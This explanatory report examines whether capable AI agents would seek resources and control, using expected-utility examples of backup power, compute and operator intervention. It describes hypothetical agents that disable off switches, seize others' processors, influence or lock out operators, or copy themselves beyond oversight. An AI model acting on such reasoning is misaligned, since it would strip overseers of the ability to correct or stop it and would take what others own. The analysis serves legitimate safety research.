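# Would a capable AI agent seek control of its environment? Resource acquisition as a convergent instrumental goal

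## The claim, its origin and the example of a problem-solving agent

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that capable agents will tend to share certain intermediate goals even if their final goals have nothing in common: staying in operation, keeping the goals they have, improving their own abilities and gathering resources. Philosophers and computer scientists developed the idea with artificial intelligence in mind, and it is one of the main reasons for worrying that a machine built for a harmless purpose could do serious harm. This report focuses on resources, which are things an agent can use for many different ends. The pressing ones for an AI system are electricity, money and compute (processor time and the hardware that supplies it).

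A company might use an AI agent to solve problems such as proving theorems, designing molecules and repairing software. If the agent's goal is to keep solving them, it could reason that it needs backup power because a power cut would stop it, money because somebody will switch off its servers if the bills aren't paid, and more processors because they would let it solve more problems sooner. Its instructions mention none of these resources. The manager of a data centre would reason in much the same way, and nobody would be alarmed, but it is hard to say where the reasoning stops. The premise that more secure electricity means more solved problems seems to justify installing a battery in the server room, which threatens no one, but also controlling which parts of a city lose power during a shortage, which could.

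### Goals and expected utility

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. In the example, the agent's final goal is to solve problems. An instrumental goal, such as having electricity, is something the agent wants because it helps achieve a final goal. An instrumental goal is convergent if agents with very different final goals would share it. Having electricity is one such goal, because a program that designs drugs and one that writes advertisements both need it to run.

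An agent can seek electricity without valuing it for its own sake. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend), compares this to air travel. Everyone on a plane has a ticket, but they bought it to get somewhere, not because they love buying tickets. The entry also sketches a test for convergence. It considers all the goals that can be stated as short computer programs, along with the best plan an agent could discover for each, and counts a strategy as convergent if at least 90% of those plans include it. Arbital acknowledges that the threshold is arbitrary. The test is a thought experiment, so judging whether a strategy passes depends on intuition about how the count would come out.

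Goals also differ in whether they can be completed. An agent with a bounded goal, such as solving a fixed list of a hundred problems, can finish, whereas more resources can always help an agent with an open-ended goal, such as solving as many problems as possible. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. That machine would be foolish to stockpile anything, because doing so would delay the milk. Similarly, Arbital's entry says that an agent with bounded tasks and a built-in penalty for side effects would probably take only the minimum it needs. But the entry treats such agents as special cases that must be deliberately engineered and that revert to the default if the engineering fails.

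Most versions of the argument assume an agent that maximises expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. The expected utility of an act is the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability and added up:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

Suppose the problem-solving agent scores one point per solved problem. It can spend the day on ten routine problems that it is sure to solve, which earns 10 points. Or it can try a new method with a 30% chance of solving forty problems and a 70% chance of solving none, which has an expected score of 0.3 × 40 = 12. It tries the new method. Now suppose a faster processor would raise the 30% to 50%. The expected score would then be 20, so the agent has a reason to get the processor, even though nobody told it to want one, as long as getting it takes less than eight problems' worth of effort.

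### Four versions of the argument

The oldest of the well-known examples involves a problem-solving agent. Marvin Minsky, co-founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, once suggested that a program designed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, might take over all the resources of the Earth to build supercomputers for the job. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig reported the suggestion in the 2003 edition of their textbook on AI. It is tentative and comes with little supporting argument. The goal is bounded, since one proof or disproof would achieve it, but the demand for resources is large because nobody knows in advance how much computing the answer needs.

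Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave the idea a general form. Omohundro (2008) opens by arguing that even a chess-playing robot will be dangerous unless its builders design it very carefully. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk from the year before, he says the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, by which he means space, time, free energy and matter. Having more of these helps with "almost all goals", and a machine that cares only about chess has no prior reason to avoid hurting anyone to get them.

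Omohundro expected this of machines in general because of a theorem from economics, which holds that an agent is open to exploitation if it does not act as if it maximised expected utility. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy. Omohundro thought that a machine that could inspect and rewrite itself would remove such faults and come to behave like a rational economic agent.

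A later version comes closest to the problem-solving agent. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) describes a chess robot that needs computation to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors. It therefore forms subgoals of getting more of both, which lead it to break into computers and rob banks. If others hold the resources, it has reason to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". The passage does not explain when a machine would choose trade over theft. The step from buying books to robbing banks assumes that nothing in the robot's goal counts against robbery. Omohundro says explicitly that the robot's utility function gives no negative weight to murder.

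Omohundro allowed for exceptions from the start. The abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), posted ahead of publication, defines drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) concedes that the logic fails for "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, though he thought these irrelevant to most real systems. His remedy is to give the machines cooperative goals and surround them with laws and enforcement, as people do with one another.

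Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, turned the drives into a thesis and paired it with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent machine might therefore care only about the digits of pi. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists five things such a machine would probably seek anyway: self-preservation, the preservation of its goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* keeps the list. He went further than Omohundro on resources, arguing that an agent with mature technology could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, including faster thinking, backup systems and "perimeter defenses", and that such projects could use up more than a planet. A machine that wanted only digits of pi would, in many situations, have reason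 to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate potential threats to itself. He did not think a bounded goal would reliably prevent this, because an agent may keep doubting whether it has finished.

Bostrom attached important qualifications to his conclusion. His case for unlimited acquisition concerns what he called a singleton, a superintelligence without serious rivals. He wrote that agents that lack the technology to acquire resources easily, or that compete with others of similar power, may often find acquisition not worth the effort. He added that strategic considerations complicate the question in ways "that we do not currently fully comprehend". He also did not rely on Omohundro's theorem. An agent with somewhat incoherent preferences or beliefs loses little if it never meets anyone clever enough to exploit it. These qualifications make his argument weaker for a problem-solving agent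 that rents servers in a world full of other agents, companies and governments.

Stuart Russell's version is the best known and has the least to do with resources. His 2016 Scientific American article, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, describes a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. Nobody has to program it to stay on, because that goal follows from the task. Russell's claim depends on the robot having no other instruction and being certain of this one. He argued that a robot uncertain about what people value would benefit from leaving the switch alone, because a person who reaches for it is probably preventing a mistake.

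Most AI experts in one survey knew little or nothing about the term "instrumental convergence". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports responses from 111 experts, about a tenth of those contacted. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of the term. A table in the paper, however, lists 63% as having never heard of it or only heard of it, which leaves 37% who knew at least a little about it. These figures are inconsistent, but both are minorities. Yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs, so some respondents must have accepted much of the conclusion without being familiar with the term.

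### Useful, pursued, pursued to catastrophe

Bostrom's statement of the thesis makes two claims. The first is that certain instrumental values are convergent, in that attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for a wide range of goals and situations. The second, which he infers from the first, is that "these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The 2014 wording, which Gallow quotes, changes little more than the last few words. Gallow rejects the inference. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also separates the two claims, and adds a stronger one that he thinks the argument for catastrophe requires.

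Applied to resources, Thorstad's Goal Realization, or the usefulness claim, is that having more resources would help with most final goals. This claim is about goals, and it is hard to dispute. His Goal Pursuit, or the pursuit claim, is that most capable agents would in fact try to get more resources. This claim is about what agents do. Agents have several goals at once, and pursuing something can have drawbacks, so a thing can be useful to them and still not worth pursuing. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, or the catastrophic pursuit claim, is that most capable agents would pursue resources or power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

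Thorstad uses money to illustrate the differences between them. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he hopes his employer will keep paying him every month. But he would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity, which he attributes partly to most people finding the prospect unappealing. The example works for people because they have such scruples. Omohundro's chess robot is designed without any, so the disagreement is largely about whether real AI systems will resemble Thorstad or the robot.

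These claims are easy to confuse. Thorstad points to several recent papers that define instrumental convergence as the usefulness claim alone, and a reader who accepts that definition may go on to accept a forecast without noticing. Gallow finds the same ambiguity in the phrase "will be incentivised", which can mean that a machine would benefit from having something or that it would be rational for the machine to pursue it. Even when something would benefit an agent, the agent has to notice the benefit before it will pursue it. Arbital makes this a condition, saying that a system will not see more computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and that it achieves more with more computing power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) likewise counts a system's awareness that it is an AI among the preconditions of the danger.

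The best-known argument that uses these claims is Carlsmith's (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It has six premises about what will happen by 2070, each conditional on the ones before: (1) people will be able to build powerful AI agents at an affordable price; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the misaligned ones will seek power over humans in high-impact ways; (5) the problem will grow until humanity has lost all power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith assigned rough probabilities to these premises and arrived at about 5% for all six being true. As Thorstad reads the argument, instrumental convergence supports two of its claims: that power-seeking is likely, because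 power helps with so many goals, and that alignment is difficult, because useful goals that power would not help with are hard to find. The usefulness of power does not by itself support the fifth or sixth premise. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise finds that getting from convergent power-seeking to catastrophic risk requires two further assumptions: that developers cannot reliably remove the tendency before deployment, and that superhuman agents seeking power could do catastrophic harm.

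### From a battery to the grid

"More resources" can mean a spare battery or a national power grid, and evidence that an agent would seek the battery is poor evidence that it would seek the grid. This report therefore distinguishes three levels of behaviour. Self-maintenance is keeping the agent running with what its operators gave it or what it may properly obtain, such as a backup battery. Expansion is obtaining more resources than the operators gave it, by permitted means or not. Control of the environment is being able to decide what happens to things outside the agent, including things that other people own or run.

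For the problem-solving agent, renewing the lease on its servers is self-maintenance. Renting a hundred more with money it has earned is expansion, which may be legitimate. Running its calculations on a stranger's computers without asking is both expansion and control, because the agent gains compute by deciding what someone else's machines do. An agent can also take control without expanding. Russell's coffee robot acquires no resources when it disables its off switch, but it takes away people's ability to stop it. That makes the act a form of control over the environment, even though it resembles self-maintenance.

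The early examples move through these steps very quickly. In one sentence, Minsky's program goes from working on a conjecture to taking over the whole Earth. Omohundro's robot seeks chess tutors and then robs banks. Bostrom lists backup systems and perimeter defences together, as if an agent with reason to build one would have reason to build the other. Each author gives the agent a single goal and leaves out most of the usual reasons not to take the next step, or sets them aside for a machine that is powerful enough. These reasons are the price, the risk of getting caught, other people's objections and anything else the agent might care about. When they are included, the reasoning still supports getting a battery, provided that power cuts are likely enough and the battery is cheap enough.

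## What backup power is worth to the agent

Backup power would help almost any agent that runs on electricity. It is harder to show that the agent would pursue it, because getting backup power takes time and money that the agent could spend on something else. Gallow uses himself as an example. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he cares more about the time it would take than about the money, and he might well fail. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on how much time and money the attempt takes, how likely it is to succeed, what happens if it fails, and what else the agent could do. For his milk-fetching machine, the delay alone is reason enough not to pursue backup power.

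Some definitions of power leave out these costs. If power means the ability to pursue your ends at no cost, then more power is always useful. Gallow points out that more cost-free birthday candles would always be useful too, which gives no reason to expect robots to use them. Other writers define power as having more options. Gallow replies that choosing among more options takes longer, and that having more options than everyone else can provoke resentment and competition, both of which an agent that controlled a city's electricity would face.

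A common reply is that acquiring resources would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligent machine than for people, so it would pursue many things that people don't. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent does not want, so assuming that the downsides are small means assuming something about what the machine wants. Anyone who thinks, as Bostrom does, that a superintelligence could have any desires at all cannot justify that assumption.

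This answer works well for a machine whose desires are unknown, but less well for an agent whose goal is known. If the agent cares only about solving problems, getting a battery means giving up the problems it could have solved with the same time and money, and anyone can estimate how many. That number may not fall much as the agent becomes more capable, because a faster agent can arrange a battery in less time but could also have solved more problems in that time. The answer is more convincing about the risk of failure, since a more capable agent may be better at avoiding detection.

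### One battery, two batteries and the grid

Suppose an agent solves one problem a day and will run for 1,000 days. Each day there is a 1% chance of a power cut that stops it from solving that day's problem, so it expects to lose 10 problems. Arranging a battery would take two days, during which the agent would solve nothing, but the battery would cover 95% of the power cuts. The agent would give up 2 problems to save 9.5, a net gain of 7.5, so it should get the battery.

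With the battery in place, the agent expects to lose only half a problem over the 1,000 days. A second, equally reliable backup would save 95% of that half, or 0.475 problems, but getting it would again mean solving 2 fewer problems, so the agent should do without it.

Control of the grid could at best end power cuts, which would save the remaining 0.5 problems. But people might notice and shut the agent down for good, and if that happened at the start, it would lose all 1,000 problems. A 0.05% chance of this (1 in 2,000) is an expected loss of half a problem, which cancels the gain. If the chance is any higher, taking control is a bad choice even if it requires no effort.

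| Step | Cost in problems | Problems saved | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First battery | 2 | 9.5 | Yes, by 7.5 |
| Second backup | 2 | 0.475 | No |
| Control of the grid | No effort, but a risk of losing 1,000 | At most 0.5 | Only if the risk is below 0.05% |

Each safeguard can save only what the earlier ones have left exposed, so protection loses value as the remaining risk falls. The rule for taking control is also simple. If V is the number of problems the agent would solve with no interruptions, R is the loss it still expects after its other precautions, and k is the effort that taking control requires, then control is worth attempting only if

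chance of being stopped < (R − k) / V

The battery reduces R. If no battery were available, R would be 10 and the agent could accept a risk of up to 1%, but with the battery it can accept only up to 0.05%. In the early versions of the argument, a reason to seek some security is also a reason to keep seeking more, but in this example getting the battery removes most of the reason for wanting the grid.

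Making the agent more capable does not change this by itself. Suppose it becomes ten times faster at everything, so it can solve 10,000 problems in the same period and loses ten for each day without power. The first battery now saves 95 problems, and buying it still means solving 2 fewer. A second backup saves 4.75, so the agent should buy that one as well. It would then lose only a quarter of a problem to the remaining power cuts, and the highest risk it could accept for control of the grid falls to one in 40,000. The more capable agent therefore has more reason to protect its own supply and less to gain from controlling the grid. However, the actual risk may have fallen too if the agent has become better at hiding what it does, and we can't tell from the example by how much.

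The agent must also be able to attempt control. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project, argues that Omohundro's chess robot would not be. According to the post, a chess program searches among chess moves and its goal has no meaning outside that search, so stealing computers is not one of its options, however useful it would be. But the post accepts that a system with options beyond the game could be expected to find such tactics. An agent that can write code, send messages and spend money has far more options than a chess program, so the objection applies to fewer systems than it once did.

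### Where the conclusion reverses

The power cuts in the example are accidental, brief and easy to guard against. Other threats give different results, and for some of them control is the better choice.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the operators will switch the agent off permanently at the halfway point. The agent then expects to lose 150 problems, and an ordinary battery doesn't help because the operators can disconnect it. If we set R = 150 in the rule and ignore effort, the agent should try to take control if its chance of being stopped is below 15%. If the operators are certain to switch it off tomorrow, it has almost nothing left to lose, so any plan with more than about one chance in a thousand of success is better than waiting. Russell's coffee robot is in roughly this position whenever someone reaches for its switch. When operators may want to switch the agent off, a battery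 is self-maintenance only if they can disconnect it. A battery they cannot disconnect is a form of control because it takes away their ability to stop the agent, even though the agent has touched nothing outside its own server room.

A longer future does not raise the highest risk of getting caught that the agent would accept. If it runs for a million days instead of a thousand, it expects to lose 500 problems to power cuts with one battery. But getting caught would now lose it a million problems, so the highest acceptable risk is still 0.05%. The longer future also justifies more backups, and three batteries would reduce the expected loss to 1.25 problems and the acceptable risk to one in 800,000. Effort does become less of an obstacle, since a plan that takes as much work as solving 100 problems is worthwhile if it saves 500 problems but not if it saves half of one.

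The result is very different if one event can end the agent's work for good. Suppose that on any given day there is a one in 100,000 chance that the grid fails permanently, and that no backup can keep the agent running afterward. Over 1,000 days, the agent can expect to solve about 5 fewer problems because of this threat, and it could accept a 0.5% risk to remove it. Over a million days, the failure is almost certain to happen. The agent can then expect to solve only about 100,000 of its million problems, so it should try to take control even if the attempt has nearly a 90% chance of failing.

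That calculation assumes that the agent values a problem solved in two thousand years as much as one solved today. An agent may instead discount later results, multiplying their value by a number below 1, the discount factor, for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.999 per day, solving one problem a day forever is worth as much as solving 1,000 today. The loss from the same permanent threat is then equivalent to about 10 problems, and the highest acceptable risk drops from 90% to about 1%. So a long future reverses the conclusion only for an agent that is patient enough to care about it and faces a threat it cannot otherwise survive.

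Sometimes only control would remove a threat. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an electricity shortage in which the grid company cuts off data centres for 300 days. The agent expects to lose 60 problems, no battery lasts that long, and a risk of up to 6% would be acceptable. But if the agent could move its work to another region and lose only 20 problems, control would save it just those 20, and the acceptable risk would be 2%. In general, control is worth no more than what the agent would lose by using the best alternative, including any losses the alternative doesn't prevent. There are many other ways to secure electricity, including generators, other suppliers and contracts for priority supply. Whether an agent would pay for these or steal them is a separate question. There may be no such alternative when the threat is a decision by the people in charge.

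### Saving for a rainy day

The agent in the example buys whole batteries, one at a time. Economists have studied a similar problem in which a person can keep a reserve of any size in case their income fails. They call this precautionary saving, meaning saving against bad luck rather than for retirement or a house. Carroll (1992), an early statement of the buffer-stock model, cites evidence that consumers save more when fears of unemployment are high or rising, even after accounting for the income they expect.

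In this model, people are impatient and would run their savings down if they faced no risk. Risk gives them a reason to save, and that reason is stronger the less they have. *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving* (Carroll and Shanker, 2025) describes the target as the level of savings at which the two motives balance. Someone below the target saves and someone above it spends, so savings tend to return to it. Risk matters less to rich people because they pay for little of their spending out of income that could disappear. The agent's second battery was a bad purchase for a similar reason.

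The simplest worked case is a worker who might lose her job permanently and cannot insure against it. Carroll and Toche (2009), in *A Tractable Model of Buffer Stock Saving*, derive a formula for her target. In its simplest version, which assumes that she is less averse to risk than studies of real people suggest, it is approximately

target ≈ 1 + 1 / [(g − r) + δ(1 + (g + δ − r)/p)]

The target is a multiple of her yearly income and includes the current year's pay. Her yearly chance of losing the job is p, the interest rate is r, her income grows at rate g while she stays employed, and she discounts the future at rate δ, so a higher δ means less patience.

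Suppose her income grows by 2% a year, her savings earn 3% and she discounts the future at 5%. If she has a 5% chance of losing her job each year, the formula gives a savings target of 13.5 years' income. The target is this high because in the model she never works again after losing her job. With a 1% chance it falls to about 5.2 years' income, and with a 0.1% chance to about 1.5. Risk gives her a reason to save, but only up to a limit, and the limit is lower when the risk is lower.

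Patience has a much larger effect. If the risk stays at 5% but she discounts the future at 2% instead of 5%, the target rises from 13.5 years' income to about 72. At a discount rate of 1%, the denominator of the fraction is zero, so there is no finite target.

The limit therefore depends on an impatience condition. In the more general model, where income also rises and falls at random, Carroll and Shanker call it strong growth impatience:

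E[(Rβ)^(1/ρ) / G] < 1

R is what one dollar of savings becomes after a year, β is the discount factor, ρ measures how strongly the person dislikes risk, and G is the uncertain growth factor of her long-run income. The top of the fraction is how fast she would let her spending grow without risk. The condition requires that, averaged over the possible outcomes, this growth be less than the growth of her income. Carroll and Shanker prove that a target ratio of savings to income exists under this condition and two technical ones that ensure the problem has a sensible solution. Because the target is a ratio, a person whose income keeps growing will keep adding to her savings.

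If long-run income neither grows nor fluctuates, the condition reduces to βR < 1, meaning the return on savings is too small to make up for the delay in spending. According to *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity* (2018), sufficiently rich consumers then spend more than the interest they earn and so draw down their wealth.

Rich people do not seem to behave like this. *A Theory of the Saving Rate of the Rich* (2020) proves that in the standard models the saving rate becomes negative at very high wealth, although the observed saving rates of the rich are positive. One explanation in the paper is that people differ in their patience or in the returns they earn. In that setting the impatience condition can fail, and the saving rate then approaches 100% as wealth grows. Carroll and Toche call consumers "pathologically patient" if they would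 hoard any extra resources to spend even more in the distant future. The mathematics allows such consumers, but economists usually assume them away because the models would otherwise have no sensible solution.

An AI agent could easily be pathologically patient by this standard. If it does not care when its problems get solved, its discount factor is 1, and the simple condition holds only if its savings earn no return. Stored electricity meets that requirement because batteries leak charge and wear out, which puts R below 1, but invested money usually earns a return. The comparison therefore suggests that even a very patient agent would want only a finite stock of batteries. It does not show the same for funding or compute, whose value may not level off when more of them means more solved problems.

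The comparison is also loose because people and the agent save for different reasons. People in the buffer-stock model save because each extra dollar of spending matters less to them than the last, which makes a sudden loss of income especially painful. An agent that values each solved problem equally wants a reserve only because power cuts interrupt its work. Even so, a risk to the agent's supply can justify a reserve without justifying unlimited accumulation. Whether it does depends on how patient the agent is and what the reserve earns.

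### An incentive of unknown size

A recent preprint, dated August 2026, tries to get an incentive for control directly from an agent's need to keep running. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, is concerned with people's power to stop or redirect an agent, rather than with power cuts, but the reasoning has the same structure as the outage example. Most goals take time to achieve. During that time the agent has to stay in operation and its goal has to stay the same. If people can intervene at any moment, the agent can expect to achieve

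X* − d, where d = v × L

X* is what the agent would achieve if nobody ever intervened, v is the probability that somebody does, and L is the loss the agent expects if they do. As long as v and L are positive, so is d, and anything that makes intervention less likely without changing X* or L increases what the agent can expect to achieve. This is true whether the agent proves theorems or designs molecules.

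Clark presents this as a partial answer to Gallow, whose formal results assume that a machine's desires are a random draw from all possible desires. The derivation doesn't need that assumption, because it works for any goal that requires the agent to keep running. But it shows only that d is greater than zero, and Clark concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". The same gap separates the usefulness claim from the pursuit claim. The agent would be better off if people intervened less, just as Gallow would be better off with a billion dollars, but it doesn't follow that the attempt is worth making in either case.

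To find out whether it is, Clark compares four responses: accepting the risk of intervention, becoming indispensable, influencing the people in charge, and removing their ability to intervene. The net gain from any of them over simply accepting the risk is

qΔ − c − p(d′ − d)

The attempt has probability q of succeeding and recovering Δ of the expected loss. Making it loses the agent c. The attempt also has probability p of provoking an intervention that would not otherwise have happened, which would cause a loss of d′.

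Suppose the agent faces a 2% chance of an intervention that would make it solve 500 fewer problems, so d is 10. It could run a campaign to win over its operators, which would mean solving 3 fewer problems but has a 50% chance of halving d. There is also a 1% chance that the operators discover the campaign and respond in a way that makes the agent lose 900 problems instead of d. The net gain is 2.5 − 3 − 8.9 = −9.4, so the agent does better by accepting the risk of intervention. If the chance of intervention is 60%, d is 300 and the net gain is 75 − 3 − 6 = 66, so the campaign becomes worthwhile when the operators are a serious threat, as with the grid.

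The incentive also weakens as the agent acts on it. No attempt can recover more than d, so none is worthwhile once d falls below c/q, which is 6 problems for this campaign. If no available action is worthwhile, Clark writes, the expected loss gives the agent something to regret but no reason to act.

Removing people altogether would also deprive the agent of the electricity, hardware, repairs and money they supply. If the agent would solve 200 fewer problems without these, and only 10 fewer because people can intervene, then removing people would be a mistake even if it took no effort and was certain to succeed. Clark notes that this reason for keeping people is much weaker if the agent locks out only its own operators while everyone else keeps running the power stations, and that a more capable agent may need people less. The agent could also copy itself to infrastructure that nobody else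 controls. This would end the risk of intervention without a confrontation, but the agent would then have to supply everything for itself, including power. The same generator could therefore be a precaution against storms or a step towards escape, depending on who can turn it off.

The derivation applies only to agents that see no value in being corrected. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent has misunderstood its instructions and is producing worthless answers, and that its operators would notice halfway through and correct it. Their oversight then saves 25 problems in expectation, more than the 10 it loses, so the agent has reason to protect their ability to intervene. Russell similarly argues that a robot unsure of what people want should leave its off switch alone, but here the agent need only doubt its work, not its goal. Clark suspects that agents normally treat their goals as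 settled, but calls this a conjecture and describes the present evidence as mixed.

Clark also tested whether current AI systems can work out the incentive. Eight models from different developers were given the premises in neutral language, including the premise that intervention has no corrective value, and asked to derive what follows. Of 79 answers, 76 included the conclusion that possible intervention lowers the agent's expected success, and 60 included the further conclusion that the agent has reason to make intervention less likely or less damaging. Six of the eight models completed the derivation in most of their attempts. The test was small, and the answers were scored by a single AI model that was not blind to their origin. The results are some evidence that present systems could recognize the benefit, which an agent must do before it can pursue that benefit. But the models were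 reasoning about an imaginary agent with a stipulated goal, and Clark draws no conclusion from their answers about what any deployed system wants.

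## Goals that are never finished and doubts that never reach zero

A battery helps the agent solve only the problems that power cuts would have interrupted, while the benefit of extra compute has no such limit. If an agent that solves one problem a day doubles its processors, it may solve two a day, and if it doubles them again, four. Money is useful in the same way as long as it can buy compute. An agent with an open-ended goal never reaches a point where more capacity stops being useful, and this is the best informal reason to expect it to expand.

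Arbital states the condition in terms of energy. A goal gives an agent reason to use every available joule if, for any plan, another plan uses one more joule and has a higher expected utility. Making paperclips meets this condition, and so does keeping a single button pressed for as long as possible, since the agent could always add to the fortress around the button and raise its chance of success, say from 0.999 to 0.9999.

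Arbital also warns that a strategy has to beat the alternatives, not just doing nothing. A $20,000 plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but a $400 ticket would be better. The problem-solving agent might likewise double its output by writing a better algorithm, with no new hardware. In the battery example, an easy alternative removed most of the reason to go further. This agent would still have reason to add processors, because they would double the output of the better algorithm too.

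This also changes how much risk the agent would accept. In the outage example, it would try to take control of the grid only if its chance of being stopped was below 0.05%. Now suppose an agent with an open-ended goal expects to solve 1,000 problems. It could solve 2,000 by seizing someone else's processors, but would solve none if the attempt failed. It should try if its chance of failing is below 50%. But if it could rent the same processors and solve 1,980 problems after paying for them, seizing them would gain only another 20, and it should try only if its chance of failing is below 1%. The open-ended goal gives the agent a strong reason to expand, but a much weaker reason to expand by force when it can pay.

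*Superintelligence 12*, Grace's 2014 reading guide to part of Bostrom's book, includes an objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker. He argues that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and that the wish to dominate others is a product of natural selection in humans. The argument from compute doesn't depend on that wish, because the agent expands only to solve more problems. Pinker is right, though, that intelligence doesn't determine the goal, and an agent that wanted only ten solutions would have much less use for a thousand processors.

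### The effect of patience

Expansion takes time, so its value depends on how much the agent cares about later results. Suppose the agent solves one problem a day indefinitely, or spends its first 100 days on nothing but doubling its compute and then solves two a day. With a daily discount factor of d, the two plans are worth

start at once: 1 / (1 − d)

double first: 2 × d¹⁰⁰ / (1 − d)

| Daily discount factor | Start at once | Double first |
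|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 73 |
| 0.993 | 143 | 142 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | about 1,810 |

The impatient agent in the first row should start work, and the patient one in the last row should expand. The plans are equally good at a discount factor of about 0.993. An agent with that discount factor is not very patient, since it cares about a problem solved in a year's time only 8% as much as one solved today.

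Whether an agent gains from acquiring resources depends on the delay as much as on its patience. If doubling took one day instead of 100, any agent with a daily discount factor above 0.5 would gain from it. Renting servers can take minutes, so an agent too impatient to build a data centre could still gain from renting space in one.

Diminishing returns reduce the benefit of acquiring more compute first. If the remaining problems are so hard that twice the compute solves only 20% more of them, the patient agent still gains by doubling its compute first, with 1,086 against 1,000. If twice the compute solves only 10% more, doubling first leaves the agent slightly worse off, with 995 against 1,000.

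With constant returns, the patient agent faces the same choice after each doubling. Doubling again multiplies the value of its future by 1.81, so starting work now is never the best plan. If it follows this reasoning, it never solves a problem, which makes it an extreme case of the "pathologically patient" saver.

Growth usually gets harder, which again limits how much an agent should expand. Suppose each doubling takes twice as long as the one before: 100 days, then 200, 400 and 800. The patient agent should stop after three doublings, because a fourth would lower the total value from about 3,970 to about 3,570. It ends up with eight times its original compute. An agent that didn't discount and expected to run forever would still have no reason to stop.

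### Doubts about a finished job

In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that an agent may keep expanding even if its goal is bounded and it has no use for results beyond a set number. His example is a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, it still can't rule out that it miscounted or that its memories are false. If nothing else matters to it, even a tiny increase in certainty is better than stopping, so it keeps checking and building equipment to check with. Bostrom calls this infrastructure profusion.

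Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, makes a similar point with a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water and it floods the room. Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines the broom running a program that picks the action with the highest expected score. The broom gets no extra points for extra water. But if the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it will use them to work on the last 0.1%, because the cauldron might have a leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. Soares concludes that maximising the expected score makes a bounded goal open-ended.

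Both arguments hold only if the extra certainty is worth more than the resources used to get it. Suppose finishing the list is worth 1, there is a 1% chance that it contains an undetected error, and each check halves that chance. The first check is worth 0.005, the second 0.0025, and so on. If each check uses resources worth 0.0001, the sixth is still worth making, because it gains about 0.00016, but the seventh would gain only 0.00008. The agent stops after six checks, with a 0.016% chance of error remaining.

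If checking carries no penalty, the agent never stops. Even a very small penalty sets a limit. If the penalty were a thousand times smaller, the agent would stop after sixteen checks, only ten more than before. A reader's comment under Grace's guide makes the same point in practical terms, saying that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that could never stop optimising.

The reply works only if the agent takes into account the time and electricity it spends on checking. An agent with an open-ended goal always does, because it could spend that time solving new problems. A bounded goal is worse in this respect, because an agent that wants nothing beyond its list has no other use for its time once the list is finished, and its goal doesn't include someone else's electricity bill.

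Other people's reactions may still deter the agent from stealing more computers. After six checks, the extra computers could improve its chance of success by at most 0.016 percentage points. If the operators would respond to the theft by switching it off, it would lose almost nothing, since the solutions would still exist. But even a 0.02% chance that they would throw the solutions away, because they no longer trusted them, should deter it. An agent with a recurring goal, such as solving a hundred problems every year, has more to lose. Being caught this year would put every later year's list at risk, which is a large loss to risk for one more recount.

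More checking also has limits. A second count can catch a miscount, but if the agent suspects that its senses or memories are unreliable in general, it will read every new instrument through the same senses and store every result in the same memory. Bostrom's conclusion requires that some doubt always remains and also that more equipment can always reduce it, which is much harder to accept.

### Settling for good enough

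Another way to stop the checking is to build an agent that doesn't maximise. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, used the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes an agent that values each paperclip equally and is content with an expected total of nine. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, it has reached its target and can stop checking, even though 10% of the doubt remains.

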